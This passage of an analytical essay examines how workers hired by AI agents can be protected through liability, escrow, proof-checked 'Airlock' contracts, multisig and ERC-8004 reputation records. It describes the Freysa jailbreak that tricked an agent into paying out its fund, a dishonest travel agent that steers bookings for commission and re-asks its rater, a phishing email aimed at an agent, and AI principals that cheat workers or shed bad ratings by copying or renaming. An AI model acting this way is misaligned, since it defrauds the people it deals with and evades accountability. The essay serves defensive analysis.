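A registered company may still have no money. News Anyway describes Andon Market as a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, a company that Andon Labs fully owns. The staff are better off with a contract from Andon Labs itself. If a subsidiary had employed them, they could ordinarily have claimed only against that subsidiary's assets, because owners are not normally liable for a company's debts.

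Suppose a subsidiary closes with $10,000 in the bank, owing $8,000 in recent wages and $22,500 in rent. American bankruptcy law ranks recent wages, up to a limit per worker, ahead of ordinary debts such as rent, so the staff might recover nearly all their wages after the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. But a lender with security over all the company's assets would be paid first, which could leave the staff with nothing. An AI manager might create this risk unintentionally. bzh.life reports that Luna applied for credit, and a loan secured on the shop's assets would put the lender ahead of the staff. Ship crews are better protected when an employer disappears, because they can claim against insurance and the ship itself.

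Workers abroad would face further obstacles to collecting their pay. PYMNTS reports that Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while working through a country menu on a contractor website. A worker abroad could in principle sue a Californian company in California, but would probably need a lawyer there. If the worker won a judgment at home instead, a California court would have to recognize it before the worker could collect.

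A worker's legal status may also depend on the country. The JURIST commentary notes that Britain's Supreme Court held in 2021 that Uber drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, while a Dutch appeals court took the opposite view of similar drivers in January 2026. The commentary suggests that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case for treating the worker as an employee. If an AI directs a photographer from one doorway to the next, its operator might therefore have to pay more than the agreed fee in one country but not in another.

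Many claims are too small to be worth pursuing. Moffatt won, but only about 15 months after the conversation with the chatbot. Employees in California have an easier route, since the state's Labor Commissioner hears wage claims without charging a fee or requiring a lawyer. An employer that willfully withholds a departing employee's final wages can owe a further day's pay for each day of delay, up to 30 days. For someone who earns $160 a day and is owed $320, the penalty could reach $4,800, which gives the employer a reason to pay on time. A freelancer with an unpaid $25 job has no such penalty to claim, and two hours of their time on paperwork could easily be worth more than $25.

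### A company with nobody in it

Andon Labs has founders and staff who can correct Luna. In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company with no such people. As the JURIST commentary retells it, the company gradually replaces its workers with machines and hands its decisions to computers. It then buys back its own shares until it has no owner. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice.

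Such a company would still legally owe its workers their wages. It could hold a bank account and buy insurance, and a court could seize its assets. In this respect its workers would be better off than people hired by an anonymous account on RentAHuman. But nobody could add money when the account ran low or correct the payroll after a cancelled shift. California lets employees hold some owners, directors, officers and managers personally liable for certain wage violations, but only natural persons, so the workers would lose that protection too.

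The AI's judgment would then matter for wages again, because it would determine whether the company kept enough cash to pay them. Luna once ordered too many kinds of scented candles. That mistake costs Andon Market's parent company some money, but a similar one could use up the payroll of a company with little cash and no people behind it.

In its announcement, Andon Labs qualified its assurance that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone with the words "For now". It predicted that humans would not be able to stay in the loop and that such guarantees would become "intractable". That may be true of reviewing every dismissal, but it is a poor reason to give up guaranteed pay. A company could put three months' wages in an account that its AI manager cannot touch, and staff would receive the money without anyone having to review the manager's decisions.

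## Payment held by software until the work is proved

Wages are safe from an AI manager in an account it cannot access, but someone still has to decide when to release them. On RentAHuman, the employer decides. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes leaving the decision to a program that pays when it receives a mathematical proof that the agreed condition holds.

They designed the system for AI agents that work for people or for other agents. They argue that instructions and written agreements are only text, which cannot make an agent comply. An agent may make a mistake, obey a malicious web page or favor the company that built it. Penalties may not help either, because an agent might not care about them and compensation cannot undo every harm. So the system is meant to make breaking the agreement impossible.

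### How the Airlock works

The two parties sign a contract in a precise language that a computer can check. The contract has clauses that must hold at every moment, such as a spending limit, and a goal that completes the job once it is met. Some questions can't be reduced to a formula, such as whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties appoint an "expert", a fixed procedure whose verdict counts as the truth under the contract. The expert can be a human reviewer or a particular AI model with a particular prompt.

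The agent doing the work runs inside a program called the Airlock, which also holds the escrow. The agent can affect the outside world only through the tools listed in the contract:

1. The agent requests an action, such as booking a room, and attaches a proof that the action keeps every clause.
2. The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove, using the contract, a description of what the tool might do, and the information the agent can see.
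3. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. If not, nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.
4. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock releases the escrow without asking the client. If the deadline comes first, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the client.

In symbols, let C(s) mean that the clauses hold in state s, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that an action with input i, starting from s, could pass through or end in state s′. The agent must prove that

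D(i, s, s′) ⟹ C(s′) for every s′,

and must do so for every starting state that fits what it can see. It must also prove that D lists at least one outcome. Otherwise an action that nobody had described would pass automatically, since none of its listed outcomes breaks a clause.

If an agent has a spending limit of B and has already committed b, it may make a payment of up to q only if b + q ≤ B. The Airlock records the full q before it sends the payment. If it waited for receipts instead, an agent with a limit of 2,000 and 900 already spent could send two payments of 700 in quick succession. Each would seem to bring the total to 1,600, but the agent would end up spending 2,300.

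Finding a proof can take a lot of searching, but checking one is easy. The agent, which nobody trusts, therefore does the hard part.

### A travel contract with 300 euros in escrow

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent, which the family cannot inspect, to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300 euro payment in escrow. The trip has a separate budget of 2,000 euros. The agent may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels that the expert, an AI model working from photos and reviews, has rated at least 7 out of 10.

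Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with a dishonest agent. It tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 because the Airlock has recorded the verdict. It then books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros. Later, the agent gets an email made to look like it came from the visa office, with a request to send the passport to an unfamiliar address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock can block the Belvedere booking and the passport transfer without detecting the commission or the fake email, because neither request can come with a valid proof.

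The agent also tries to collect the 300 euros while the visa is still pending, and fails. Once it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, it asks again, and the Airlock pays the agency without giving the family a chance to refuse.

But if the consulate rejects the application, the Airlock refunds the whole 300 euros to the family, even if the agent booked every night and filed a perfect application. A careful agency would ask for part of the fee to depend only on the bookings. Similarly, a careful worker whose contract depends on someone else's decision would ask for part of the pay to depend only on their own work.

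### What the proofs establish

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever the agent requests. They also prove that a standard contract ends in at most one of three ways: it never starts because a condition such as the deposit is missing, it settles after the agent has proved the goal, or the Airlock terminates it. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

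They do not prove that the money arrives. The Airlock can order a transfer that a bank then freezes or loses. The lobster job in Mexico may have gone wrong after the transfer was ordered, if the payment did leave escrow as the agent wrote.

The theorems hold even if the agent is dishonest or incompetent, but they assume that the proof checker is sound, the Airlock's software runs unaltered, the agent has no other way to act, and the description of each tool includes everything that tool could do. To check which software is running, the parties can use remote attestation, in which the computer's hardware produces a signed report of the program. Few people hired for an errand could read such a report, so most would have to trust an app or a reviewer to read it for them.

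The contract's records must also match the world. A genuine confirmation from a hotel proves that the hotel sent it, but the hotel can still cancel the room. The clauses must also capture what the parties want. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, so the agent could satisfy every clause by booking a useless trip. They suggest using AI to search for such gaps before anyone signs.

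Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, has verified the theorems, and the code is public. But the paper does not test whether people can write good contracts this way, or whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough.

### The photography errand in an Airlock

In the travel contract, the AI agent is the contractor. In the photography errand, it is the client, and the contractor is a person. The contract could work like this:

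1. The AI principal and a named worker sign. The contract specifies the building, the photographs, a judge and a deadline of 6 p.m. on Friday.
2. The AI principal deposits 100 in the Airlock. The contract does not start without the deposit, so the worker can confirm that the money is there before setting out.
3. The worker takes the photographs and uploads them. The judge records whether they are acceptable.
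4. If they are, the worker's app requests payment and the Airlock sends the 100. The AI principal cannot stop it.
5. If the judge has accepted nothing by the deadline, the AI principal gets its 100 back.

The worker would not need to know any mathematics. Once the record reads "accepted", the proof is trivial and an app could produce it. In the travel example, the proof for the final payment is a single automated command.

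This arrangement fixes the problem in RentAHuman's Instagram job, because the AI principal has chosen the worker and locked the money before the work begins. It also removes the AI principal's power to reject good photographs. But the 6 p.m. deadline favors the AI principal, because if the worker uploads good photographs at 5:50 and the judge takes 20 minutes, the Airlock refunds the money. The parties could avoid this by letting the judge finish reviewing anything uploaded before the deadline, and by treating the work as accepted if the judge takes too long to respond.

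They should also decide when the AI principal receives the photographs. If it gets them immediately, it profits from every wrongful rejection and would prefer a judge that rejects too often. The Airlock can remove this motive by holding both the photographs and the money until settlement and then exchanging them, so that the AI principal loses its gain of 25 if the work is wrongly rejected. This works for anything digital, but the Airlock cannot hold back a parcel that the worker has already delivered.

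### Somebody has to judge the photographs

The Airlock can prove that the judge accepted the photographs. It cannot prove that the worker went to the building.

Photographic proof of delivery can be faked. *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) reports that a driver in Austin, Texas, accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered and sent an AI-generated picture of the food at the customer's door. According to The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas*, the picture roughly matched the real door, including the leaded glass and tiled porch, but its flat lighting and airbrushed look revealed that it was fake. DoorDash refunded the customer and banned the driver.

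The customer caught the fraud easily because he knew his own door and had no food. An AI principal that wants photographs of a building it has never seen has neither advantage. It could ask for something hard to prepare in advance, such as live video or a photograph with a number written on a sheet of paper, where the AI sends the number only when the worker arrives. This makes faking harder, though a good enough video generator could still do it.

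How accurate does the judge have to be? Let g be the chance that it accepts genuine photographs and f the chance that it accepts fakes. A worker who makes the trip earns 100g − 40 on average, and one who stays at home and generates pictures earns 100f. Honesty pays better only if

g − f > 0.4.

A judge that accepts 95 percent of genuine photographs and 50 percent of fakes narrowly passes, since the honest worker earns 55 on average and the cheat earns 50. If the judge accepted 60 percent of fakes, cheating would pay better. The AI principal also loses 100 on every fake it pays for, as much as it gains from four honest errands.

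For a parcel, the judge could rely on a report from the recipient. But recipients can lie, especially if they get to keep the parcel and share the refund. A signature would only prove who sent the report.

Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that how someone presents evidence can influence an expert. They recommend testing the expert on borderline and deliberately misleading cases, fixing what evidence it receives, and limiting how often anyone can ask again. Before accepting the job, a worker could run a simple version of this test by submitting a few old photographs of other buildings to see whether the judge's standards are reasonable.

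### Smart contracts have the same blind spot

A smart contract can hold the 100 without an Airlock. *The Agent Economy* describes it as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court in one. In its example, an agent locks a payment in the contract and hires another agent to run a computation. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof of the result, and the contract verifies the proof and releases the payment.

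No such proof exists for an errand across town. A smart contract for the errand would have to wait for a judge's message, and it could verify only that the judge had sent it. Services that supply blockchains with outside facts are called oracles. An oracle that accepts a fake photograph will release the money, just as a mistaken expert would in an Airlock.

A smart contract controls only what happens on its blockchain. It can lock cryptocurrency, but it cannot stop an agent from emailing a passport to a stranger. An Airlock can, because it holds the passport and is the agent's only route to the email system. The Airlock can also pay through ordinary services, or use a blockchain for the payment alone. But the parties must rely on the computer that runs it and on every outside service it uses.

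A smart contract may be enough for a worker who is happy to be paid in cryptocurrency and has only the wage to protect, but one who has to hand over an identity document has more reason to want an Airlock.

### Freysa: a fund guarded by an AI's judgment

Money on a blockchain isn't in escrow if an AI can decide to send it elsewhere. In November 2024, the makers of an AI agent called Freysa gave it control of a cryptocurrency prize fund and told it never to release the money. The public could pay to send it messages, and whoever persuaded it to release the fund would win it.

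The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts to get Freysa to release its money. Some appealed to trust between humans and machines, and others posed as security auditors. The winner, p0pular.eth, convinced Freysa that its function for approving transfers was meant for incoming money, then offered to donate $100. Freysa called the function to accept the donation and paid out $47,316.05.

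Freysa broke its rule because it misunderstood what its own action would do, and a stricter rule would not have corrected the misunderstanding. Charging for attempts didn't protect the fund either. The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78 percent more, so the last would have cost about $420. But 70 percent of the fees went into the prize, and even at $420 a message, a one percent chance of winning $47,000 made another attempt worthwhile.

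Even an AI that resists nearly every attempt to persuade it to give away money will probably fail if enough people try. If each attempt has a 0.2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 482 succeeds is 1 − 0.998⁴⁸², or about 62 percent. A worker whose wage sits in an account controlled by the AI principal could lose it to anyone else who can send the AI a message. The AI principal may intend to pay and still have nothing left when the worker returns.

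Since then, researchers have built more systems that enforce limits outside the model. Ciliberto and colleagues compare these systems with instructions and with AI monitors that look for attacks. Instructions and monitors can make a breach less likely but can't guarantee against one, and researchers have to run experiments to measure how well they resist attacks. CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates an AI system's planning from untrusted data and restricts which tools the system can use. These restrictions hold even if an attack manipulates the model, but someone still has to write rules that permit only safe actions.

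An Airlock would have stopped Freysa's payment if the contract had included a clause that the fund must never shrink, because the transfer would have broken that clause regardless of what Freysa believed about the function. The clause would also have made the contest impossible to win.

An AI judge reintroduces some of Freysa's weakness, since a cheat can try to persuade the judge instead of the employer. Limiting the number of attempts matters a great deal. If a judge accepts each fake photograph half the time and a worker may upload three different ones, the judge will accept at least one 87.5 percent of the time. In the travel contract, the same evidence always gets the same verdict, but a slightly altered photograph may count as new evidence unless the contract rules that out.

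### When the custodian steals the money

RentAHuman and similar marketplaces hold escrow themselves, so a worker has to trust the marketplace. A licensed company is overseen by a regulator, and its owner can be sued. Dark-net drug markets, websites that use Tor software to conceal who runs and uses them, show what can happen without these protections. Buyers pay into the market's escrow, and the market pays the seller after delivery.

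The system often worked. *Updating Escrow* (Horton-Eddison, 2017) reports that users of Silk Road, an early market, had great trust in its escrow and largely followed its rules. But in October 2013 the FBI took over the site, and buyers and sellers lost the bitcoin they had in escrow, worth millions of dollars. At other markets, the operators closed the site and kept the money it held, which is called an exit scam.

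Wall Street Market, a dark web marketplace, had about 5,400 sellers and 1.15 million customers. On 16 April 2019, sellers found they could not collect the money in escrow. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged at the time, in *Three Germans Who Allegedly Operated Dark Web Marketplace*, that the administrators had taken everything in escrow and in user accounts, which investigators put at about $11 million. German police arrested three men a week later.

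The owner of Incognito Market, Rui-Siang Lin, closed it in March 2024 and stole at least $1 million that users had on deposit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *"Incognito Market" Owner Sentenced To 30 Years*, the market took 5 percent of each sale and sold more than $105 million of drugs in about 41 months, which works out to roughly $128,000 a month in commission. The theft was worth about eight months of commission. An operator who expected to be caught sooner than that would gain by taking the money, just as an employer gains by cheating on what it knows is the last job.

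The temptation to steal customers' money can be greatest when sales are highest. Abacus Market had its highest monthly sales, $6.3 million, in June 2025, after police closed a rival and its customers moved to Abacus. Users began to report trouble withdrawing money late that month, and the site disappeared in early July. TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* suggests that the surge in customers made the operators fear arrest, though the company, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, cannot rule out a secret police seizure.

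Buyers still seem to value escrow. Chun (2019) found that cocaine listings on another site, Dream Market, had lower prices without escrow, even though nearly all sellers had high ratings. Chun interprets the gap as the discount that well-rated sellers must offer when buyers have to trust them directly.

### Two signatures out of three

A dark-net market cannot steal money that it cannot move alone. In two-of-three escrow, the payment sits at a blockchain address with three keys, and any two of them can release it. Horton-Eddison describes how the buyer, the seller and the market each hold one. Applied to the errand, with the AI principal as buyer and the worker as seller, it would work as follows:

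| What happens | Who signs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The photographs are good and the AI principal agrees | AI principal and worker | The worker gets 100 |
| The AI principal refuses to pay for good photographs | Worker and marketplace | The worker gets 100 |
| The worker never makes the trip | AI principal and marketplace | The AI principal gets its money back |
| The marketplace disappears | AI principal and worker | They can still settle between themselves |

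If the marketplace disappears, the worker is in a weaker position than the table suggests. The AI principal already has the photographs and gains nothing by signing. It could demand half the wage for its signature. In the version Horton-Eddison describes, the buyer and seller each add a refundable deposit to the payment. If the AI principal had added 20, it would have to sign to get the 20 back. A deposit larger than the wage would give it a stronger reason to sign, but would also tie up more of its money.

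The scheme fails if two key holders work together. This is a particular danger with AI, because one operator could run both the AI principal and a supposedly independent AI judge, and so control two of the three keys. A worker needs to know who operates the judge as well as the employer. The scheme also doesn't make the judge more accurate.

In July 2017, four of the five most popular drug markets offered escrow with several signatures. Central escrow survived, as Wall Street Market and Incognito show, although Horton-Eddison had expected it to disappear soon. One reason may be that the newer method was hard to use, which he acknowledged. The label "multiple signatures" can also mislead, because a market may offer them and still hold some users' money itself. TRM Labs describes Abacus as having both multiple signatures and a central deposit wallet, and users with money in that wallet would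 still have depended on the operators. A worker should therefore check who can move the payment before starting a job.

### What a deposit cannot cover

Besides taking money, Lin threatened to publish the purchase histories and cryptocurrency addresses of Incognito's users unless they paid him. Two-of-three escrow would have protected their payments but not their records. A marketplace that collects workers' identity documents could make the same threat.

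Escrow doesn't protect people from arrest either. One seller on Wall Street Market received a 12-year sentence after a customer died of an overdose. The DEA's *California Man Sentenced to Over 26 Years for Using the Dark Web* (2026) describes another seller, whom police arrested after he agreed to supply undercover agents. An escrow could have paid both men promptly for every sale. They knew they were selling drugs, unlike a worker whom an AI deceives about the purpose of an errand, but money held in escrow wouldn't help that worker in court either.

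Besides the wage, an AI principal could lock up money to help a worker who gets injured. If it deposited 20,000 for the photography errand, holding that sum for a day at 5 percent interest would cost less than 3, well below its gain of 25. But it would need to have the 20,000, and some injuries take months to show. Holding the deposit for a year would cost 1,000 in interest, as much as it gains from 40 errands. Somebody would also have to decide whether the errand caused the injury and how much the worker should receive, which is far harder than judging a photograph. Insurance needs less money per errand because one fund covers many workers, who will not all get hurt.

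For rewards due far in the future, the custodian also has to last. A custodian with a 3 percent chance each year of failing or stealing the money has about a 74 percent chance of still holding a deposit after ten years. Wall Street Market operated for nearly three years and Incognito for less than four. A contract that names a particular AI model as its judge also depends on that model being available when the reward is due. The shop in San Francisco changed its manager's model at least twice within months.

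An AI principal may be unable to deposit a very large reward. If it offers a share of a fortune it hasn't made yet, it can't put that money in escrow.

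## Reputation records for AI agents that can be copied, renamed or retrained

An AI principal with nothing to deposit may still have a reputation to lose. If workers can look up how it treated the people it hired before, failing to pay someone should make it harder for the AI to get help in the future. But this works only if the record stays attached to whoever broke the promise, and an AI system can change its name or model far more easily than a person can change identity.

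ERC-8004 is a standard for keeping reputation records for AI agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain. According to Singh (2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later.

### How an agent gets a record

A draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard lets anyone with a blockchain wallet register an agent. The registry creates a numbered token, and whoever holds the token owns the agent's entry. The owner can link the entry to a file with the agent's name, a description, and the addresses where other software can reach it. The owner writes this file and can edit it at any time. The owner can also transfer the token to someone else, who then takes over the agent's number and its past ratings.

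Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) describes a rating as a number, labels for what the number measures, and an optional link to evidence. In the first draft of ERC-8004 (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent had to authorize clients before they could rate it. The version now in use drops this step, so any wallet can rate an agent except those of its owner and anyone the owner has authorized to manage it. The reviewer doesn't need to have dealt with the agent.

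Under the first draft, an AI principal that planned to withhold wages could also have refused the worker permission to complain. Now the worker can complain without permission, but so can people who have never dealt with the agent. The standard was also written for buyers rating agents that sell them services. The example labels in SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* include uptime, response time and revenue, but none covers whether an agent paid the people it hired. A worker could create a label for this, but later workers would have to know to look for it.

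The registry has no official score. Someone who looks up an agent can read the individual ratings or ask for an average over reviewers they choose. One early rating, shown in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), gives an agent 80 but doesn't mention any task the agent did. The comment reads, "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry."

### What the ratings are worth

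In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, covering 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings. They also collected the linked files, the transaction fees and the payments they could trace.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
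| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of leaving a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 7 percent of all the agents had a valid file that listed a service, and a listed service may not work. Many of the rest are empty entries. On Ethereum, 53 percent had no file, and 1 percent of wallets owned 58.5 percent of the agents. Some of this has innocent explanations. For example, the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to other wallets.

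A rating without evidence may still be honest, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly accept. Only 6.2 percent had. The researchers recommend that every rating point to a settled payment or a confirmed task. A worker who was cheated has no payment to show, so accepting only payments would exclude the people with the most to report. Those workers would need proof that the AI principal had accepted them for the job.

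Ratings are also easy to fake, partly because the numbers have no common scale. Some reviewers on Base entered an agent's revenue in dollars, while others used scales from 0 to 5 or from 0 to 100. The registry will average them all, and it accepts enormous numbers, so a single rating can move the average anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a reviewer can move the average to t by submitting

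(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

Capping ratings at 100 would help only a little. Raising the average of n ratings from m to t would then take n(t − m)/(100 − t) perfect ratings, rounded up. An AI principal with 20 ratings averaging 60 would need 60 perfect ratings to reach 90, at a cost of about 16 cents on Base or $3.30 on Ethereum. For the typical agent in the study, one perfect rating was enough. An AI principal that could keep 100 by cheating on the photography errand could use this method to attract its next victim very cheaply.

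The ban on rating one's own agent doesn't prevent this, because an owner can open new wallets and rate the agent from those. Posing as many people this way is called a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues looked for such reviewers by tracing where each wallet got its first money and flagging groups with a common source. In a separate case on Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 did nothing afterwards. Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

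Accounts funded from the same source may have different owners. For example, customers who withdraw their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange could look like a coordinated group. The true share of fake reviewers may therefore be lower than the table suggests, though the lack of evidence behind nearly all the ratings doesn't depend on how reviewers were grouped. The study also did not measure whether anyone lost money by trusting a false score. It covered agents in general, and about two-thirds of those with a usable description advertised trading or similar financial services, so we can learn little from it about how AI employers treat people.

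The standard's designers warned about Sybil attacks and never offered the raw average as a verdict. They expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that even an accurate score doesn't limit how much someone stakes on it. A good record on $5 jobs doesn't protect against an agent that takes the chance to cheat on a $1,000 one.

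### When a new name costs nothing

Suppose every rating were honest. An AI principal with a terrible record could still register again and start with a clean one.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models reputation in a large online community whose members can change their names. Members meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see how members have acted under each name. After each round, a fraction α of the members leave and newcomers replace them.

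If names are permanent, members of a community can cooperate with everybody except those who cheated in the last round, and nobody gains by cheating. If members can change names at will, a cheater can come back as a newcomer. The community could threaten to end all cooperation as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake would end it for everyone.

A harsher custom, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", can survive mistakes. Established members often take advantage of newcomers, who put up with it because they will be treated well once they have a record. This discourages cheating because a cheat who takes a new name is treated as a newcomer again.

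The dues reduce the average gain per round from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of members who leave each round. If a tenth leave, the community loses about 5 percent of its possible gain. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. Workers are therefore sensible to distrust unknown AI employers, even though this is unfair to the honest ones.

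In the photography errand, workers could collect dues by demanding payment in advance from any new name. Suppose half of them take the 100 and stay at home. A new AI principal would then lose 37.5 per errand on average, while an established one would gain 25. After two errands, an AI that had cheated and changed its name would be 125 behind an established one, which is more than the 100 it could have gained by cheating. An honest newcomer would lose the same amount per errand.

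An entry fee works similarly. If a new name cost slightly more than 100, nobody would gain by cheating once and starting again, but an honest AI principal would need more than four errands to earn the fee back. Friedman and Resnick warn that a fee can keep out poorer members and still be too small to deter rich ones from cheating. A refundable bond is easier on honest newcomers, but somebody has to decide when a newcomer forfeits it. One participant in the standard's public discussion, also titled *ERC-8004*, proposed that agents put up a stake when they register.

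Friedman and Resnick prefer a pseudonym that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks who is asking and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, so members stay anonymous but can't start again under a new one. This is hard to apply to AI agents because it isn't clear what counts as one agent. If every running copy could get a pseudonym, one operator could collect thousands. The intermediary would have to issue pseudonyms to the people or companies behind the agents, and the reputation would then belong to the operator.

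### A copy can cheat under another name

A person who cheats under a false name is still limited by having one body and a fixed number of hours in the day. An AI operator can run one copy under a name with a clean record while another, under a new name, accepts people's work and never pays them. The cheating doesn't harm the good name, which attracts the valuable jobs.

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) distinguish an agent's protocol identity, such as its number in a registry, from its economic identity, the party that bears the consequences. ERC-8004 records only the number. Each blockchain also keeps its own ratings, so an operator who runs a second copy of an agent on another chain needs to do little to hide it. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the agents' scores on the two chains were essentially unrelated.

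*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a non-transferable identity that links an agent's entries on several blockchains. An entry's owner has to sign to add it. This would help an honest agent carry its good record to a new blockchain, but a dishonest one could leave a bad entry unlinked.

### A new model can inherit a good name

Retraining or replacing a model causes the opposite problem, because the agent keeps its name, as Luna did at Andon Market, but may no longer behave as it did when it earned its ratings. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, a participant asked whether there was any way to ensure consistent behavior. Registration doesn't guarantee it, since the owner can replace the model without changing the agent's number.

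Old ratings therefore become less informative to the worker. Suppose an AI principal's present model pays 95 percent of the time, a replacement would pay 30 percent of the time, and there is a 15 percent chance of a replacement in each round. The chance of payment is about 85 percent one round later. After ten rounds without new ratings, it falls to 43 percent, barely above the 40 percent that makes the errand worth taking.

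The prospect of replacement can also weaken the AI principal's own reason to pay. In the errand, an employer that will lose all future work if it cheats should pay if its weight on the next round, d, is at least 0.8. With d at 0.9, future errands are worth 225 to it, comfortably more than the 100 it could keep by cheating. Now suppose there is a 15 percent chance each round that another model will replace it, and that it places no value on what the replacement earns. Its weight on the next round becomes

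0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765.

Future errands are then worth only about 81, so it does better by cheating. Any chance of replacement above about 11 percent per round would have this effect.

The result depends on the model being indifferent to its successor's earnings. If the successor would keep earning 25 per errand, and the present model gave those earnings even 13 percent of the weight it gives its own, it would still do better to pay. If it cared about its operator's earnings, replacement would make no difference, because the operator collects the money whichever model is running. A worker can't easily find out whose earnings the AI principal cares about.

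An operator might also replace its model, blame unpaid wages on the old one, announce that the problem is fixed and keep the agent's name. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, cheating is more tempting for an established agent if it can keep part of its record afterwards than if it has to start again from nothing. Workers therefore have good reason to count the old model's debts against that name until somebody pays them.

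### Two instances may not keep each other's promises

Even without retraining, the AI that makes a promise may not be the one that has to keep it. An operator may use one instance of a model (a running copy with its own instructions and conversation) to recruit workers and another to approve payments.

Suppose the recruiting instance, which is instructed to fill the job quickly, promises the photographer 100 plus 15 for a taxi. The payment instance is instructed to control costs and can see only a listing for 100, so it pays 100 and rejects the taxi claim. The photographer is left 15 short, even though neither instance lied and the underlying model may be perfectly reliable at keeping promises it has a record of.

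A cryptographic signature would prove that the promise came from the AI principal's account, but the instance that handles payment must also receive the promise and have instructions to follow it. The operator could require every instance to record its promises in a shared file and make the payment instance check that file. Workers can't inspect this arrangement, so it is safer for them to get any extra written into the job listing or the escrow terms before starting.

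Ratings can also hide whether an AI principal keeps promises beyond the listed wage. If it paid 50 workers that wage and promised none of them anything extra, the next worker can't tell from its perfect score whether it will reimburse a taxi fare.

### Many copies have more to lose

So far, copying has made AI principals harder to trust. But it can also make them easier to trust if all the copies use the same name, because every copy then loses its future work if one copy's cheating becomes public.

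Suppose N copies each do one errand per round. One copy can gain 100 by cheating, but if this becomes known, the group loses future errands worth 25Nd/(1 − d). Paying is therefore better for the group if

d ≥ 4/(N + 4).

This gives a minimum weight of 0.8 for one copy, as before, and about 0.29 for ten. The AI principal whose weight had dropped to 0.765 would have reason to pay if at least one other copy shared its name.

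A single copy has little reason to keep a promise to cover the 20,000 accident, but a group of copies that share a name could have enough. If d is 0.9, each copy's future errands are worth 225, so 89 copies would together lose slightly more than 20,000 by refusing to pay. This is one of the few cases in which reputation could give an AI reason to protect the people it hires as well as pay them.

The argument assumes that the copy deciding whether to pay cares about what the others lose, but a copy might care only about its own task. It also assumes that the cheating becomes public. If workers heard about it only one time in ten, ten copies would have no more to lose on average than one. Finally, the copies could all cheat at once, gaining 100N instead of 100, which would bring the required weight back up to 0.8 however many copies there are.

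Gatta and colleagues find the same tension in a more general model. A better reputation attracts more business, so an agent has more to lose by cheating but can also steal more at once. Let θ be what a cheat can take from each unit of business, f the honest profit on it, and β the weight on the next round. If reputations change slowly and nobody has put up a stake, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting whenever

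θ > f/(1 − β).

In the errand example, a cheat keeps 125 and an honest employer earns 25, so cheating is more profitable when the employer's weight on the next round is below 0.8. An impatient AI principal with an excellent record could be more dangerous than one with a modest record, because more workers would trust it when it decided to cheat. Gatta and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the theory and did not measure them in real markets, so we can't use the model to estimate how common such agents are.

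### Whose reputation can a worker check?

A rating is useful only if the worker knows whom it describes. There are four main candidates.

| Whose reputation | Why it might keep its promises | What a worker can check |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | Little reason, since it may end with the conversation | Almost nothing |
| The model | Its training may make it reliable, under any operator | Published tests, but usually not which model is running |
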